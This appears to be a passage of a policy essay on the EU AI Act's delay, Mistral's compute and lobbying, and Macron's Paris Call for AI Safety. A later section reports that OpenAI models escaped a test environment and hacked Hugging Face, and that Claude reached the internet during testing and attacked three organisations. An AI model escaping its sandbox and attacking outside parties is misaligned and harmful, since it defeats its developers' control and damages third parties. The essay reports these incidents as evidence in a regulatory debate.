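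France has a better claim to have influenced the rules for regulated products. It had been asking the EU since 2024 to prevent overlap between the Act and industry-specific laws, and the omnibus includes a mechanism and guidance for doing so. But Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trace the exemption for machinery to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

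France obtained almost nothing on general-purpose models, its first concern. The systemic-risk threshold, which it had wanted revised by August 2025, is still in place. France also did not get the separate, deeper reform it proposed in January 2026.

The French government was still pursuing the matter in July 2026, when the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026), a joint meeting of the two governments, agreed that "more ambition is needed" in the talks on the remaining omnibus laws, including the digital one. The council set up a working group to help conclude those talks quickly. It also expects "tangible and measurable improvements" from the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how well the EU's digital laws work and where they overlap. The council also committed the two countries' AI safety institutes to sharing expertise, four months before the Paris Call for AI Safety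 and Security.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, believes that the Act over-regulates and places too heavy a burden on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A company that sells hiring software will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

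Anyone who agrees with her that the duties themselves are too heavy has good reason to be disappointed. Her criticism is weaker against the Commission's own reason for the delay. The Act requires companies to use good data and provide for human oversight, but technical standards turn such duties into steps that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the extra time will have made compliance cheaper without permanently removing any protection. If not, the EU will face the same choice again.

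The argument from global competition is less convincing, because a delay gives American and Chinese suppliers the same relief as European ones. Members of Parliament who spoke to Euronews feared that large American companies would benefit most. Small European firms might gain more in proportion to their size, but Le Hénanff did not estimate how much.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, made a bolder case in Berlin for "learn-by-mistakes", in which companies build their products first and then look seriously at whether they are safe. This approach suits hiring or credit software less well than tools whose failures are obvious and easy to correct, because the mistakes harm applicants, who may never find out why a system rejected them. The European Commission gives this example on its page about the Act and says that existing laws offer some protection but not enough. Delaying the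 Act's safeguards by sixteen months leaves these applicants less protected for longer.

Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, think the omnibus went too far. They describe a forklift whose AI should detect a person in its path and brake, but doesn't. Under the AI Act, the maker of such a system would have had to meet binding requirements on its data, cybersecurity and quality management. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent requirements for AI, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They add that exempting machinery was unnecessary because the Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

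The immediate loss is smaller than their talk of a two-year limbo suggests. Under the original timetable, the Act's duties on AI in machinery would have started in August 2027, and other regulated products now have until August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline and its rules apply at once, workers will wait one year longer than under the original law, and no longer than users of lifts or medical devices.

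Their concern about what comes afterwards is harder to dismiss, because nobody yet knows how many of the AI Act's requirements the Commission will carry over. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. The forklift's maker would then escape the stricter duties even after the new rules take effect.

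## Did the rules hold back European AI, and do models themselves need rules?

Macron's warning in Toulouse was about the future, but it was persuasive partly because Europe was already far behind in 2023. Simplifying and delaying the Act through the omnibus should help to close that gap if regulation caused it, but will make little difference if the causes lie elsewhere.

### Europe was behind before the duties began

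According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $47.4 billion into American AI companies in 2022 and $4.4 billion into British ones. By 2024 the American figure had reached $109.1 billion. Stanford counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions that year, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance and China 15%.

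Recent deals suggest that the funding gap is still very wide. Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a huge sum for a European start-up. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, raised $13 billion in the same month and another $30 billion in February 2026.

The AI Act's requirements cannot explain the 2023 gap, because none of them applied until 2025. Investors may have reacted earlier, since they knew from April 2021 that a law was coming. But Parliament added the rules for models only in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

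Britain offers a rough comparison, since Macron named it as the rival that would not have such rules, and it still has no equivalent of the Act. Private AI investment there was $4.5 billion in 2024, almost the same as two years earlier, while American investment had more than doubled. Being outside the Act did not bring Britain investment on the American scale. Google had owned DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, since 2014, long before the Act was proposed.

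Britain kept the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, after leaving the EU, so comparing the two can't show whether that older regulation held both back. This weakness in the comparison helps Macron's side, because there is good evidence that the GDPR did harm. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect.

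Small app makers differ from AI laboratories, and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. Still, the study makes it hard to dismiss Macron's general worry that rules can stop companies from ever starting. It gives much weaker support to his specific complaint about the AI Act.

### What the Act requires of Mistral

Mistral was Macron's own example, so its models are a fair test of how heavy the duties are. Every general-purpose AI model carries the basic ones, and training compute decides whether the law presumes a systemic risk. Mistral does not publish that number, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

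training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and only those it uses for each token count here. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The results below assume that Mistral used the same amount.

| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training operations | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
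|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | 6.6 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 111% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |

Mistral Large 2 was therefore probably a systemic-risk model, and Epoch AI's own estimate is higher, at about 2 × 10^25. Mistral Large 3 is harder to classify. It has 675 billion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them for each token, so it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a lot but not impossible. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which could reach 10^25 operations in a little over three months at 40% of their rated speed.

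Mistral has until August 2027 to make Large 2 comply, because it released the model before the duties took effect. Large 3 had to comply from the day of its release. Anyone may download and reuse Large 3 freely, so Mistral is exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the model did cross the threshold, Mistral would lose the exemption and take on the systemic-risk duties. It could try to persuade the Commission that the model posed no such risk.

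The heavier duties reached Mistral sooner than the 2023 talk of a threshold for American giants had implied, but they do not seem to have deterred the company. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause of the Act. But a week later, Mistral said it would sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models.

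The best-known forecasts of compliance costs date from 2021 and concern high-risk systems, not models. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million. Much of the difference arises because the centre assumed the company would have to build a quality management system from scratch. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank funded partly by large American technology companies. Both organisations had a position to defend, and neither forecast is much use for estimating Mistral's costs.

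As a hypothetical example, if Mistral employed 20 people on compliance at €150,000 each, it would spend €3 million a year. That is about 0.2% of what it raised in September 2025, but almost 3% of its first funding round in 2023. Compliance costs are therefore a more serious concern for a new company than for Mistral today.

### Macron's remedies of December 2026

Macron's fear had changed little by June 2026, when he warned at VivaTech that Europeans would become "consumers of a technology made by others" (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). This time he urged his audience to support open source and prefer European technology.

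On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the Tech Creators summit in Paris. In *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026), the Élysée, the French president's office, names eight companies at the centre of the summit: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The aim was to help European technology grow large enough to compete worldwide.

At the summit, European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, started it with the Commission. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating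 countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

That computing time equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, or 36 times the Act's threshold. This is a lot of computing for a research laboratory. The private money is modest by comparison. It comes to €160 million a year, less than a tenth of what Mistral raised in its September 2025 funding round.

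EFAI addresses the shortages of capital and computing power that Vestager cited in defending the Act. Macron had asked for both investment and lighter rules since 2023, so EFAI isn't an admission that he was wrong about the law. But if EFAI released a general-purpose model trained with even a small part of its computing time, it might have to meet the duties he had opposed.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, three weeks before the summit, Macron had brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and by video. They discussed the risks of the most advanced AI models, which he said pose "real risks to our collective security", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.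 Its main commitments are these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do, where their limits lie and which risks they know of. They will also install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use".
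- All of them will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The list of signatories grew after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists, along with several smaller companies.

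Germany and Italy, France's allies in 2023, are on neither list. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works on AI risks, objected that the declaration is too weak. The wording supports that judgement, because a company could do very little and still claim to have kept its promises. The Call sets no shared limit beyond which a model is too dangerous to release, no deadline and no penalty. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. The signatories agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incidents.

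The Call is firmer in one sentence, which commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The commitment is therefore as strong as each country's law. In the EU, that law is the AI Act, including the rules on AI models that Macron attacked in Toulouse.

A weak promise can still be useful, because employees and journalists can publicly hold a company to it. Yoshua Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, who had argued in *Le Monde* in 2023 that voluntary codes were not enough, supported the Call through their organisations.

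### Whether Macron reversed himself

In 2023, Macron said that the Act should regulate uses and not technologies. The Paris Call concerns the models themselves, however they are used, and some of its commitments apply before a model has any users. On this point he did change his position, as part of a wider concern with security. In October he had devoted a whole meeting of France's defence council to AI, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026).

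His position on how to make companies comply changed much less. The duty to disclose a model's abilities and limits closely resembles the model card in the non-paper of November 2023. The non-paper was tougher in one respect, because it at least allowed for sanctions later.

France had also been absent from an earlier initiative. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for human control of the most advanced models, safety tests before release and independent evaluations. Germany and Spain signed. Hanna (2026), in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, notes that not signing did not necessarily mean France opposed the principle. That seems right, given how closely the Paris Call resembled this initiative seven weeks later.

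Macron now accepts the main premise of those who wanted binding rules for models, that models can be dangerous in themselves, but he has not accepted that they need such rules. The official text of the Call does ask for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", but the Commission could say it already has one.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 count against the view that the law should cover only uses of AI. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. No customer was using the models, so a law limited to uses such as hiring tools and medical devices would not have required either company to prevent the incidents, although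 ordinary laws against hacking exist.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

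Even the Act's model rules may not cover these cases. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubted in October that it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Paris Call's promise to be able to shut models down explicitly covers training and internal use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed it. But the Call gives nobody the power to demand answers from a company, which the Commission has under the Act.

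Macron's supporters could reply that both incidents involved American companies with far larger resources than Mistral. That is a good argument for placing the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, but not for leaving models out of the law. France had also opposed a tiered system in its non-paper.

### Mistral's lobbying and the Microsoft deal

The remaining dispute is about whose interest France was defending. Cédric O, the former digital minister who led Mistral's lobbying, was also a shareholder in the company. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives, including some from Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. The letter complicates the claim by Bengio and his co-authors that rules for models would protect European manufacturers, since leaders of some of those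 manufacturers objected to Parliament's version.

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would sell access to Mistral's models through its cloud service, Azure, and invest €15 million. Mistral also launched a new model that day, Mistral Large, but did not offer it for free download, although the company had stressed its open models during the negotiations.

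Some members of the European Parliament felt Mistral had misled them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the story about European champions now looked like a front for lobbying by large American companies. Mensch answered that Mistral remained an independent European company, wanted other distributors besides Microsoft and was still committed to open models.

The size of the deal supports his claim of independence. €15 million would buy less than 1% of Mistral at its €2 billion valuation, and Britain's competition authority concluded in May 2024 that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the company. The timing looks worse, because Mistral may well have been talking to Microsoft while French officials were presenting Mistral as Europe's answer to American dominance. Such talks would have been relevant to legislators, even if Microsoft had no say in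 what Mistral told them.

Van Sparrentak's complaint is valid even if there was no secret arrangement. If France had succeeded in removing models from the Act, the first company to escape the heaviest duties would have been OpenAI, which developed GPT-4 and whose largest investor was Microsoft.

None of this makes the French argument wrong. The investment figures and the GDPR study don't depend on who cites them, and other participants had interests too, such as the publishers who wanted to know what developers had trained their models on. Motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, mainly the cost of compliance. Mistral knows what it has spent on meeting the Act's requirements since August 2025, and publishing the figure would help its case more than arguing again that Europe needs its own AI champions.
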